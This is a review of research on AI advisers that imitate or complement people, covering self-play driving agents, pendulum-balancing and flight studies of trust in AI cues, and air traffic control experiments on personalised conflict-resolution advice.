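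A collision rate of nearly 15 per cent is still far too high, and the researchers had stopped training while the agents were improving. A faster simulator later allowed Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, to train for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. They also added a penalty for crashing or leaving the road, and varied the amount of human data behind the anchor. Without any human data, the car caused a collision with a recorded driver in 2.1 per cent of new scenes. An anchor based on 30 minutes of driving reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and one based on three hours to 0.6. Thirty hours brought no further improvement. (These figures exclude collisions that were not the car's fault, such as a recorded driver hitting it from behind, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.)

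More humanlike driving was not always safer. On a measure of how realistic the driving looked, the car scored 0.680 without an anchor and 0.725 when anchored to 30 minutes of human data. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored higher still, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. The anchored car also left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.6 per cent without the anchor.

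The anchored car's remaining collisions were much less severe. Of these, 2 per cent involved a change of speed above 15 miles an hour, compared with about 23 per cent of the unanchored car's collisions. The unanchored car drove very fast because its reward was worth more the sooner it arrived. It finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored car took 6.4. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from slower driving, which developers could also encourage without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues argue against relying on hand-made rewards because such rewards take a lot of work and it is hard to know which will produce human-like driving.

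SPACeR, a 2025 method from Wei-Jer Chang and colleagues, used far more human data, anchoring self-play to a large model trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes. The 2026 results suggest that a much smaller anchor can be enough with plenty of simulated experience, at least in ordinary traffic. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the anchored cars caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases.

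### Where the assumptions decide the result

The closest copy of a person was not the best partner in any of the three settings. The more successful AIs combined optimisation with some knowledge of people, by inferring people's aims, predicting a partner's moves or staying close to human habits. Optimisation alone worked poorly in chess and driving but came fairly close to the best result in balancing.

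That difference may be due as much to the simulated partners as to the tasks. The digital twins accepted strange and familiar advice equally often, which removed one of the main advantages a human-like adviser might have. Tests with recorded drivers instead favor an AI that drives like the original driver, because the recorded cars move exactly as they did around the original car. An AI that retraces that car's path will miss them all, apart from errors in the data, while one that reaches a junction two seconds early may hit a driver who in reality would have braked. This bias can't explain the whole benefit, because the anchored cars also collided less among copies of themselves, where the bias is absent.

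An AI can also become too well suited to its simulated partner. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars directly against the recordings, and these cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with recorded drivers. The rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when the cars drove among copies of themselves. The chess engines also did worse when their partner's style changed.

None of these simulated partners could learn from experience to respond differently to the AI. A real balancer might stop looking at the arrows after a few bad suggestions, and a real driver might learn that a cautious car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. Researchers could program such reactions, but to make them realistic, they would first have to measure how an AI's behavior affects people's willingness to follow it.

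## Experiments with AI advice in balancing and flying

A digital twin follows a fixed share of the advice it receives, but a person can ignore an arrow, lose patience with it or come to depend on it. Mannan has studied people's reactions to such advice in three experiments. Two, run with colleagues, used the screen version of the balancing task, and the third used a flight simulator.

### Nine people with one kind of adviser

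In their first study, Mannan and colleagues had nine people balance the pendulum in its disorienting mode, first alone and later with an AI's help. The AI was an LSTM network trained to predict the joystick movements of good balancers. When it predicted that the person was in danger of crashing, a red arrow appeared in the top left or top right of the window. Each person did three 30-second trials alone, three with the original network and three with a version retrained on people's corrections.

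Unlike the joystick in the seat, this one let people choose only the direction of a push, which was always at full strength. This suits advice given as an arrow, since an arrow also shows only a direction. But it prevented people from making the small pushes typical of good balancers, so they could follow the network's directions without being able to copy its style.

With the original network's cues, people on average crashed less often, made fewer destabilising pushes and kept the pendulum moving more slowly. Most of these measures improved again with the retrained network, but by a smaller amount. The average person then performed much as the network did when it balanced alone. One participant could not keep control with the original network's help but stayed close to a central position with the retrained one.

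The published results are averages without significance tests. The solo trials came first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because people learn little in the disorienting version of the task. The close match between people's performance and the network's may also mean that the network's own skill limits how much it can help. Mannan later reported that a network of the same type, trained on the same group of good balancers, crashed eight times in 90 seconds when it worked alone. Such an adviser could help a poor balancer a good deal but would be of little use to someone who already balances as well as it does.

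People did slightly better with the retrained network's advice, although retraining had barely changed how well the network balanced. Their corrections may have made the advice easier to use. The researchers do not report which version people used first, so growing used to the arrows may also explain the improvement.

Everyone received advice from the same kind of network, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the adviser being human-like or just competent. The researchers also argue that trust is important but report no ratings of it, so that question remains open.

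### Twenty people with five assistants

In the follow-up study, Mannan and colleagues did ask about trust and compared different kinds of adviser. Twenty adults received help from the five assistants the researchers had chosen after the digital-twin tests. Three of the assistants (SAC, DDPG and the AIRL agent) were trained by reinforcement learning, and the other two were supervised models.

Participants came twice, about a week apart. In the first session, they balanced alone, then balanced with arrows from one assistant, and then watched that assistant balance while they moved the joystick to correct it. The researchers used the moments when person and assistant disagreed to fine-tune each assistant. In the second session, participants balanced alone, then with a different kind of assistant, and finally with the fine-tuned version of that assistant. Each of these stages had three 30-second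 trials. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of assistant they had, or that the last one had learned from human corrections.

In the first session, the assistants trained by reinforcement learning reduced crashes more than the supervised ones. After fine-tuning, this difference often disappeared or reversed, and the supervised assistants were on average better at slowing and steadying the pendulum. The AIRL agent often helped people crash and rock less, particularly after fine-tuning. DDPG tended to make people move faster, and fine-tuning strengthened that tendency.

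The assistants' overall benefit is less clear. To check whether people were improving through practice, the researchers gave each stage a combined score, which rose for staying near the balance point, making anticipatory pushes and recovering from large tilts, and fell for crashes and destabilising pushes. Solo scores did not differ significantly between the two sessions (p = 0.26, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). In the second session, people's solo scores also did not differ significantly from their scores with an original assistant (p = 0.37).

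Mannan and colleagues take both results as evidence that people had not learned the task. But the second result compares balancing without help to balancing with it. If practice made no difference, the result suggests that the original assistants made no detectable difference to this score either. The test combined all five assistants, so the effects of good and bad ones may have cancelled out.

The table below shows people's disagreements with each assistant, their trust in it, and how often they followed it. The trust figures are averages calculated from the published answers, on a scale from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (complete trust). The disagreements come from the first session, when each assistant had a different group of users. The other two measures come from the second session.

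| Assistant | Average disagreements | Trust: original / fine-tuned | Followed: original / fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 69.2 | 3.25 / 4.00 | 43.2 / 36.9 |
| AIRL agent | 58.8 | 3.25 / 3.75 | 44.4 / 56.4 |
| DDPG | 132.2 | 3.50 / 3.25 | 49.9 / 50.7 |
| Supervised, all skill levels, no history | 28.3 | 4.50 / 4.50 | 34.5 / 23.1 |
| Supervised, good balancers, 0.2 s of history | 28.4 | 4.25 / 4.75 | 44.4 / 30.4 |
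| All five | 63.4 | 3.75 / 4.05 | 43.3 / 39.5 |

### Were people more receptive to human-like help?

Mannan and colleagues conclude that people are "more receptive" to human-like help, as they had hypothesized. The table offers some evidence that people trust such help more, but almost none that they follow it more.

The disagreement counts are weaker evidence that people found DDPG strange than they first appear. On average, people pushed against DDPG between four and five times as often as against either supervised model, but the standard deviation was 164, larger than the average itself, so a few very high counts must account for much of the total. The AIRL agent's counts were also very uneven, with a standard deviation of 75, so its apparent difference from the supervised models may be an accident of which four people used it.

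Disagreement could also mean that either the AI or the person was wrong, because the people giving the corrections were disoriented. When DDPG balanced alone, it never crashed, and only 0.3 per cent of its pushes were destabilising. The supervised model trained on good balancers crashed eight times, and 14.8 per cent of its pushes were destabilising. People may often have been wrong when they disagreed with DDPG. Some of their agreement with the supervised model may have come from making the same mistakes, which is a reason to want a different adviser.

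The trust ratings support the claim better. Before fine-tuning, the two supervised assistants had an average trust rating of 4.4, while the three trained by reinforcement learning averaged 3.3. Four of the eight people who used a supervised assistant reported high trust or better, compared with one of the twelve who used the others. A standard t-test on the published answers suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the averages about 7 per cent of the time. The gap was almost as large after fine-tuning, although the same people gave both sets of ratings.

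However, only four people rated each assistant, so one person's answer could move an average by more than a point. The AIRL agent also fits the claim poorly. The researchers credit it with a strategy that incorporates human signals, but people trusted its original form no more than they trusted SAC, which had learned nothing from people.

Preferences seem to favour fine-tuning more strongly. Fourteen of the 20 people preferred the fine-tuned assistant, three preferred the original and three had no preference. Chance alone would rarely produce this split, but the fine-tuned assistant always came last, after people had used the original for three trials and become more familiar with the arrows. The check for learning concerned skill at balancing, and people can get better at using advice without getting better at balancing alone. A group that used the original assistant twice would have shown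 how much of the preference came from the order.

It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning made the assistants more human-like, since the researchers did not measure this directly. If it did, the effect on trust was small. Average trust rose by 0.3 points, but it fell for DDPG.

How often people followed an assistant did not match how much they said they trusted it. Over both sessions, they followed DDPG most often, 53 per cent of the time, and the AIRL agent 51 per cent of the time. They followed the supervised model trained on all skill levels least, at 32 per cent, although none of the original assistants had a higher trust rating. They also followed the fine-tuned assistants less than the original ones, by 4 percentage points in the second session and by 7 across both sessions. After fine-tuning, the supervised model trained on good balancers had the highest trust in the study, and nobody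 reported low trust in it, but the rate at which people followed it fell from 44 to 30 per cent.

The rates at which people followed the arrows include pushes they would have made anyway. Suppose someone never looks at the arrows and spends 40 per cent of the time pushing left, 40 per cent pushing right and the rest doing nothing. If the pushes are unrelated to the arrows, this person will still match at least 40 per cent of them. The average in the study was 44 per cent. Accidental matches may also be more common when an assistant's arrow points the same way for longer than when it keeps switching sides.

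Without a baseline, the 53 per cent for DDPG could mean that people followed its advice or that it tended to recommend what they were about to do. The researchers could have got a baseline from the solo trials, in which they recorded people balancing without arrows. They could have worked out what each assistant would have suggested and counted how often people pushed that way anyway.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. An appendix to Mannan's dissertation describes them as shares of the whole trial, but the assistants gave suggestions only about 72 per cent of the time. If that description is right, people followed around 60 per cent of the advice they received. On either reading, DDPG comes first and the supervised model trained on all skill levels comes last.

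People disagreed most with DDPG and also followed its advice most, but the two measures come from different situations. The researchers counted disagreements while the assistant had control, whatever the pendulum's position, whereas the arrows appeared only when the pendulum was well off balance. The assistants may differ more in style near the balance point, because stopping a fall leaves less room for differences. If so, an assistant that gives advice only in danger has less need to resemble its user than one that shares control all the time.

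The arrows also hid most of the differences between the assistants. A good balancer's small, brief pushes and DDPG's long ones both appear as an arrow pointing left or right, so the styles can be told apart only by the arrows' timing and changes of direction. People watched one assistant balance alone in the first session, but the trust ratings in the table are for a different kind of assistant, which they had never seen in control. Their reactions to the advice are therefore rather weak evidence of how they would react to the strategy itself.

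### An arrow and a ghost plane

Mannan's flight study offered a way to make an AI's strategy more visible. Its 26 participants steered a simulated plane through a series of markers by controlling its pitch and roll. They saw the plane from behind, with an altitude display and an artificial horizon. To make the task easier, the software fixed the speed at 70 per cent of the maximum and left out the rudder. The next marker was green and the others were red. For five minutes, a new course began whenever a participant crashed or collected every marker.

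The *arrow* pointed to the next marker but did not show how to reach it, while the *ghost plane* demonstrated an AI agent's manoeuvres, showing, for example, when to raise the nose or roll left. Mannan took both ideas from a project that guides health workers through ultrasound scans, in which an arrow points towards a vein and a ghost probe shows how to hold the real probe to image the heart.

In the first session, people flew without help, with the arrow, and with the ghost of the original agent, which had learned without human data. Mannan then retrained the agent on the successful flights people made with either kind of guidance. Seven to ten days later, the same people flew without help, with the retrained agent's ghost always visible, and with that ghost visible only when they seemed to need it. Mannan varied the order of the two kinds of help within each session, a safeguard that the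 second balancing study lacked.

This experiment mainly tested navigation help. Some participants may have become disoriented, but the display showed a horizon, and nothing in it took away their sense of position the way the jumping dots do in the balancing task.

| Help | Average trust (out of 7) | Perceived effect on performance (4 = none) | Markers collected, compared with flying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
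| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 | Significantly more |
| Ghost, original agent | 3.73 | 4.04 | No significant change |
| Ghost, retrained agent | 3.38 | 4.00 | No significant change |
| Ghost, retrained agent, only when needed | 4.00 | 4.65 | No significant change |

(Mannan's text gives the arrow's trust rating as 5.69, but his table lists that figure as its perceived effect on performance.)

None of the four kinds of help significantly changed the number of crashes or completed courses. All of them reduced the variation in how far the plane strayed from a direct route, which Mannan treats as a sign of less searching. The original ghost lowered the peak forces on the plane, but people spent more time upside down with it. People held the stick near its limit for more of the flight with the arrow, or with either ghost always in view.

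With the arrow, people reported less mental demand, effort and frustration than when flying alone, and rated their own performance at 3.58 out of 7 instead of 2.19. With the original ghost, the rating rose only to 2.77, and people found the flight more physically demanding.

### The drop in trust after retraining

Mannan predicted that retraining the agent on human flights would make it behave more like people, and that people would then trust it more. Instead, trust fell from 3.73 to 3.38. The retrained agent also flew less like the four people he had classed as experts. Its distance from them was 11.56, compared with 10.62 for the original agent. He concludes that trust and similarity are connected, since both fell together.

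The drop in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.195). Mannan planned the size of the study to detect large effects, so it could easily miss a real drop this small. The study also compared only one original agent with one retrained agent, so any other difference between them could explain a drop just as well as similarity could.

The week between the two flights is one such difference. In the second session, people rated their solo flying at 3.23, a point higher than in the first. Their objective scores also tended to improve, though not quite significantly (p = 0.067). Someone who has become more confident may find a ghost plane less useful and trust it less, even if the agent behind it is the same.

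The distance is a doubtful measure of what the users saw, because it ignores when an agent turns, which is what matters to someone following a ghost. The difference of 0.94 is also small compared with the range among the seven retrained versions, from 10.24 to 18.79.

Four experts are a reasonable, if small, standard for proficient human flying, but a poor guide to what the other 22 participants would have found familiar. The comparison also used the experts' solo flights, while the retrained agent had learned from guided flights, in which people tended to hold the stick near its limit for longer. The agent may have become less like the experts partly because it had learned how people fly with help.

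Mannan could have run a better test by asking people to fly with several of his seven retrained versions, chosen to differ widely in their similarity to humans. He did not test the most human-like version with people, so it is unknown whether they would have trusted its familiar style enough to overlook its poor flying. Comparing versions that were similarly proficient but differed in their similarity to humans would have been even more informative.

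The balancing study makes the drop in trust even harder to interpret. In both experiments, people rated their overall trust in the AI on the same seven-point scale. After the AI was retrained on human data, average trust rose by 0.30 in one experiment and fell by 0.35 in the other. Mannan attributes the rise to greater similarity and the fall to reduced similarity, but changes this small could also come from chance or the order of the tests.

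### The form and timing of advice

The type of display affected trust much more than retraining did. People trusted the arrow 1.77 points more than the original ghost, about five times the difference between the two agents. The arrow requires only the next marker's location and couldn't fly the plane. As with the vibrating cues in the seat experiments, people trusted it highly even though it doesn't resemble the way a person does the task.

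Participants told Mannan that the arrow was easier to understand and that they had trouble staying lined up with the ghost. This fits the distinction Dragan and colleagues draw between legible and predictable movement. An arrow shows the goal at a glance. A person following a ghost plane has to judge its tilt as it moves and copy that tilt before it changes, and may still not know where the plane is going. A ghost that flew exactly as its user would might be easier to anticipate, but the user would still have to keep watching it.

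The comparison does not isolate the effect of clarity, because the two displays also help with different parts of the task. The arrow shows people where the next marker is, and finding it was probably the main difficulty for many of them. The ghost also shows them how to fly. People may have trusted the arrow more because it was clearer or because it gave them the help they most needed. Their high rating of its effect on performance fits both explanations.

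How much the ghost helped also depended on skill. Mannan divided people into 10 novices, 12 intermediate pilots and 4 experts, based on how they had flown alone. The intermediate pilots collected significantly more markers with the original ghost and flew less violently. The experts tended to do worse with it, though four people are too few to be sure. Yet the experts reported the most trust in the AI and credited it with improving their performance, while the intermediate pilots' trust fell from about 4 to 3.2 after retraining. The people who gained most from the advice were therefore not the ones who trusted it most, so ratings alone would have been misleading about whom the ghost helped.

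People also trusted the retrained ghost more when it appeared only when needed than when it was always visible, by 0.62 points (p = 0.005). This comparison is better controlled than the one between the two agents, because the same agent was behind both displays and people used both on the same day. About 84 per cent preferred the occasional ghost. Some called the constant one distracting or mentally exhausting, and said the occasional one left them with more control.

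Their performance, however, did not differ significantly between the two forms of timing, either in crashes or in markers collected. Mannan still counts his hypothesis about timing as supported because of people's preferences, although the hypothesis had predicted fewer crashes.

The rule for showing the ghost may explain part of that result. The ghost appeared if the next marker had been out of view for more than 30 seconds, or if a program estimated at least a 30 per cent chance of a crash within the next half second. Someone who takes 0.4 seconds to react to such a warning has at most 0.1 seconds left to change the plane's course, and an unfamiliar manoeuvre takes longer to read than an arrow. An earlier warning might prevent more crashes, but it would also produce more false alarms, and the ghost would distract people more often.

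Timing could also have influenced trust in the second balancing study, where arrows were on the screen for most of each trial. The assistants differed in how often they gave advice, but these differences do not match the trust ratings well. After fine-tuning, SAC gave advice 69 per cent of the time, down from 79, and the AIRL agent gave it 86 per cent of the time, up from 79, but trust in both rose.

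## Experiments with air traffic controllers

The assistants in the balancing and flight studies differed both in skill and in how closely they resembled people, so either could explain why people trusted one more than another. Researchers working with air traffic controllers found a way to vary similarity while changing the quality of the advice much less. They also asked, more narrowly, whether people prefer advice that matches their own habits, as opposed to the habits of proficient people in general.

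### Keeping aircraft apart

A controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector and tells pilots when to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A *conflict* is a pair of aircraft that will break both limits unless someone intervenes. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software controllers use today predicts flight paths and identifies possible conflicts, but does not suggest how to resolve them.

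Most conflicts have several workable solutions. Suppose two aircraft at the same height and speed are flying at right angles towards a point 30 miles from each of them. If either aircraft turns about 14 degrees left or right, they will pass 5 miles apart, which already gives four solutions. Changing speed is less practical, because one aircraft would have to fly about a fifth slower all the way, and airliners at cruising height have only a narrow range of safe speeds. Controllers can therefore have different habits without any of them being wrong.

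Westin writes in *Strategic Conformance* (2017) that resistance from controllers has thwarted several attempts to introduce software that proposes solutions. One reason may be that the software looked for a mathematical optimum, such as the shortest route, while controllers rely on rules of thumb. Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn proposed matching the software to its user instead. They define *strategic conformance* as how closely an automated adviser's problem-solving style matches that of the individual it advises. Style includes both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but their experiments could match only the solution.

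Matching an AI system to each controller's personal style makes sense only if controllers differ from one another, since otherwise one standard system would suit them all. Each controller must also be fairly consistent over time, or there is no personal style to match.

### Advice in disguise

To test the idea, the researchers recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand. A few weeks later, they showed the same controllers the same conflicts with advice presented as a computer's. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's solution that also resolved the conflict but differed in the choice of aircraft, the type of instruction or the direction of the turn.

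The researchers rotated the traffic pattern and renamed the sector's entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise a conflict. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not noticed that any of the advice was their own.

This design has clear advantages over comparing differently trained AIs. Every suggestion was safe, both kinds appeared in the same display, and a person had thought of each one. It also avoids having to build an AI that actually acts like its user.

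However, it does not make the two kinds of advice equally good. Suppose 12 of 16 controllers solve a conflict by turning an aircraft right, and the other four turn it left. Their own solutions are mostly right turns, while the "different" solutions they receive from colleagues are mostly left turns. If right turns are popular because they work better, controllers have a reason other than familiarity to prefer their own solutions. Westin acknowledges that the conflicts in the first experiment favoured some solutions over others, for example because they needed a shorter detour. The researchers could have removed this problem by pairing controllers who had chosen different solutions and giving each the other's, so that each solution appeared equally often in both conditions.

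### Sixteen controllers in Ireland

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported the results of an experiment with 16 professional controllers, which Westin later described in full. The controllers worked at the Shannon control centre in Ireland and had an average of two and a half years' experience. Each simulated scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times real speed and contained one planned conflict among other traffic. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so the conflict could be resolved only by turning aircraft or changing their speed. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice after it appeared.

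The effect sizes in the table are calculated from the published test statistics. Each is the average difference between the two kinds of advice, divided by how much that difference varied among controllers. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted (%) | 75.0 | 56.6 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with the advice (standardised rating) | +0.23 | −0.23 | 1.06 |
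| Time to respond (seconds) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.77 |

All three differences were statistically significant. (Westin describes 16 advised scenarios per controller, which would give 256 pieces of advice in total, but he reports 512.) These results are stronger evidence than the balancing study's because they include what people did as well as what they said, and because every controller received both kinds of advice.

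Heavy traffic had almost the same effect on acceptance as similarity did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. They also agreed more with the advice when they were busy, and tended to respond faster. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. People may also check advice less carefully when it resembles what they would have done themselves. The experiment can't distinguish this from a quick but sound judgement that the advice was good.

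In half of the trials, the advice took effect automatically after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. In the other half, it took effect only if the controller consented. The choice of rule made no detectable difference, probably because controllers nearly always responded well before the time ran out.

### Rejecting their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice that were supposed to be their own solutions. This may be partly because they were told that the advice would always solve the conflict but not always in the best way, and were encouraged to find the solution they preferred. The display also made alternatives easy to find. It drew a ring around the selected aircraft and coloured the headings that would lead to a conflict, so any uncoloured heading was a possible solution.

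*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined three other explanations in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers. Controllers might be inconsistent, they might be biased against advice from a machine, or the display might not have helped them understand the advice.

Inconsistency alone could explain the rejections only if it were considerable. Suppose controllers always accept the solution they would choose that day, and accept any other workable solution 56.6 per cent of the time, the rate at which they accepted their colleagues' solutions. They would then accept 75 per cent of their own earlier solutions only if they had changed their minds about 58 per cent of them.

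Whether a controller solves a conflict the same way each time depends on what counts as the same solution. Each of the 14 controllers solved one right-angle conflict four times, in disguised form. Ten were consistent by at least one of four definitions, which were based on features such as which aircraft they moved or which one passed behind the other. Only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. Seven usually steered the aircraft they moved first behind the other, four usually steered it in front, and three did each twice. If all 14 had decided by coin toss, about five would have split evenly, so this is modest evidence of a personal style.

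Controllers did not describe their habits very accurately either. Seven had consistently made one particular aircraft pass behind the other, but when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none of them gave that answer and four gave the opposite one. So developers who want to personalise an adviser can't rely on users' descriptions of what they do.

When Westin combined the manual solutions from all of his experiments, he found that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but not in details such as whether to turn left or right. The advice in the first experiment had to specify those details, and according to the 2015 paper, some of it was an average of several earlier solutions. A controller could therefore reject "their own" solution because they had happened to choose it once, or had never chosen that exact solution. A more direct test would check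 whether the least consistent controllers rejected their own solutions most often.

To test for bias against machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so neither the supposed source of the advice nor its similarity to their own solutions could make much difference to acceptance. Two controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers tended to say that the human adviser's solutions were safer and more like their own, although both advisers had offered the same kinds of solution. Two of the five expressed no preference on any question, so this result comes from only three people, but it suggests that how similar an adviser seems may depend partly on whether people believe it is a human or a machine.

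The other nine controllers were trainees, who tested two versions of the display. One showed the safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed, while the other showed them at every speed and made it easier to see which aircraft was causing the problem. The trainees found the fuller display much better for understanding the advice, but accepted the same share of suggestions with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions based on their own style (77.8 per cent) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7 per cent), which was not a significant difference.

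*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also reports no significant effect of similarity in nine trainees. It appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as another failed replication. Nine people are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one in Ireland. Trainees may also have less settled habits for an adviser to match, and Westin expects similarity to matter mainly to experts.

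### Personal, average and optimised advice

The replays didn't require a system to learn a controller's style, but a real adviser would have to. Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation (MAHALO), a European project that ran from 2020 to 2022, tried to solve this problem. It also tested whether an adviser could gain acceptance by explaining itself instead of imitating its user.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's main experiment. Of the 34 controllers who took part, 32 provided usable results, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Other accounts of the project give the total as 35 or 36. The controllers were much more experienced than those in Ireland, averaging 21 and 16.5 years. In the first session, each solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised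 an automated agent that did the routine work and suggested a turn whenever it detected a conflict.

The suggestions came from three sources. *Personal* advice followed the individual controller's habits, *group* advice followed the whole group's habits, and *optimised* advice ignored human preferences. A neural network learned the group's habits from images of the traffic display and the solutions the controllers had chosen. A program produced the optimised advice by using reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

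Each kind of advice came with three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only a line marking the new heading. The middle level added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added text that included how far apart the two aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation in two conflicts, one with flight paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Controllers could accept or alter a suggestion, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

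The results differed between countries and conflicts:

| Country and crossing angle | Most agreement | Least agreement | Rated most like own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Personal and group | Optimised |
| Italy, 134° | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Group | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Optimised | Personal and group |

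In the first row, Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice, which was not learned from anyone, but they also rated it as more like their own solutions than the personal advice. In each case where the ratings differed clearly, controllers agreed most with the advice they considered most like their own. This supports the idea behind strategic conformance, while suggesting that the personal models had not captured what strategic conformance is supposed to match.

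The personal models may well have failed because they were based on few, inconsistent examples. The researchers had only six solutions to each conflict from each controller, and most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance between the aircraft. The neural network could not learn individual habits reliably from so little data, so the researchers built the personal models themselves by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions.

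The ratings are also open to bias because controllers judged their agreement and the similarity during the same pause, and someone who likes a suggestion may decide that they would have thought of it. Dragan and colleagues likewise found that people claimed to have expected whichever robot movement was easiest to work with.

The controllers' changes to the advice are therefore useful additional evidence. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles when the advice was optimised, 1.62 when it was personal and 1.52 when it was the group's. In the Swedish version, the average changes were 2.02 miles for optimised advice, 0.70 for personal advice and 1.45 for group advice. Controllers also changed the optimised advice most in the other Swedish conflict.

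The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy, it appeared early, suggested small turns and aimed for distances of 6.6 and 7.7 miles between aircraft, a little above the legal minimum. In Sweden, it appeared much later and aimed for more than 10 miles. Twice the required distance seems unnecessary for a program meant to minimise detours, so the Swedish controllers may have disliked this advice because it was wasteful as well as unfamiliar.

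Group advice did as well as personal advice in one Swedish conflict and clearly worse in the other. An average of people's preferences can match nobody if their habits are distinct. The group model also did not represent the Swedish controllers particularly well, because 720 of the 1,296 solutions it had learned from came from Italy. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude from the project in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that basing advice on a group's preferences does not increase acceptance or agreement. Mixed results from one imperfect group model hardly justify such a general rule.

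Effects on the other outcomes were smaller. Swedish controllers' ratings of how well they understood the advice varied significantly. They seemed to understand the group advice least in one conflict and the optimised advice least in the other, but no comparison between individual conditions was conclusive. Reported workload differed in only one of the four cases, the Italian 134-degree conflict, where it tended to rise as the advice became less personal. Swedish controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict. The project also set out to study trust, but none of the seven measures in the published experiment was a trust rating.

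### Similarity or explanation

In MAHALO, similarity affected controllers' responses more than explanation did, though its effect did not always favour the personal models. The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, and controllers tended to respond less favourably when they received more information. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the other two kinds.

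Westin and colleagues looked for the reason in how much distance each controller liked to leave between aircraft. Within each country, they compared controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised advice with those whose distance was further from it. With more explanation, the first group generally responded as well or better, while the second tended to respond less favourably. This is plausible because the fullest explanation included the exact distance at which the aircraft would pass. A controller who prefers 6 miles can more easily object to a plan for 10 if the screen shows the figure.

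The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. There are 84 possible comparisons between the two groups (seven measures, four combinations of country and conflict, and three levels of explanation), and about four of them would look significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences, one of which is in the opposite direction.

If the pattern is real, it changes what we should expect explanations to do. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the final summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, suggests that openness should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of bad advice. An explanation that made good and bad advice equally persuasive would make an adviser more popular but also more dangerous. In MAHALO, controllers seem to have used the explanations mainly to compare the advice with their own preferences, which is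 not quite the same as judging whether it was good.

Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that, in practice, an adviser that does what its user would do has little need to explain itself. But their guidelines call for software that looks for the best solution rather than purely imitating the user, adapts that solution to the user's preferences where this is safe, and explains itself when it departs from them. The distance between aircraft seems a good setting to make adjustable, because a controller who likes a wider margin could have one without the software copying the rest of that controller's habits.

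### Accepted advice and good advice

In the replay experiments, a controller who accepted all the advice would have resolved every planned conflict. The acceptance rates show how willing controllers were to use safe advice in different styles, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake. They also don't measure complementarity, since a controller's own earlier solution can't correct that controller's errors. Westin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2015 paper that strategic conformance "says nothing about the quality of decisions" and may reproduce human errors.

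Westin also warns that people can come to trust a personalised system regardless of how well it performs. Researchers could measure this risk by including flawed advice, some in the controller's own style and some in a colleague's. If controllers also accepted more of the flawed advice when it matched their own style, any benefit from the higher acceptance rate would be at least partly offset.

The 2015 paper proposes using similarity mainly to introduce a new system. The software would at first solve conflicts as its user does, then gradually move towards better solutions once the user trusted it. This could give controllers time to learn how the software works. But controllers who came to trust it while it agreed with them would have little evidence that its later, less familiar advice was sound.

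Advice can also change the habits it is meant to match. According to the CORDIS summary, MAHALO's suggestions always moved one aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. A controller who accepts such suggestions every day may gradually stop using the other method. Advice also takes time to read and compare with the controller's own plan, even when the controller rejects it, so it can add to the workload it is supposed to reduce.

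### Learning a controller's style

Other researchers have predicted individual solutions more successfully. *Conformal automation for air traffic control* describes neural networks that learn from one person's solutions and can predict the type, direction and size of that person's instructions reasonably well. In an experiment by van Rooijen and colleagues, which the MAHALO researchers summarise, 12 people with no experience as controllers each provided data for a personal network. These networks predicted people's choices significantly better than networks trained on everyone's data, and worked best for people who solved conflicts consistently.

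More recently, researchers used behaviour cloning to learn the strategies of eight experienced controllers and reported high accuracy. Accurate prediction removes one obstacle in MAHALO, but it doesn't show that controllers would or should accept the resulting advice.

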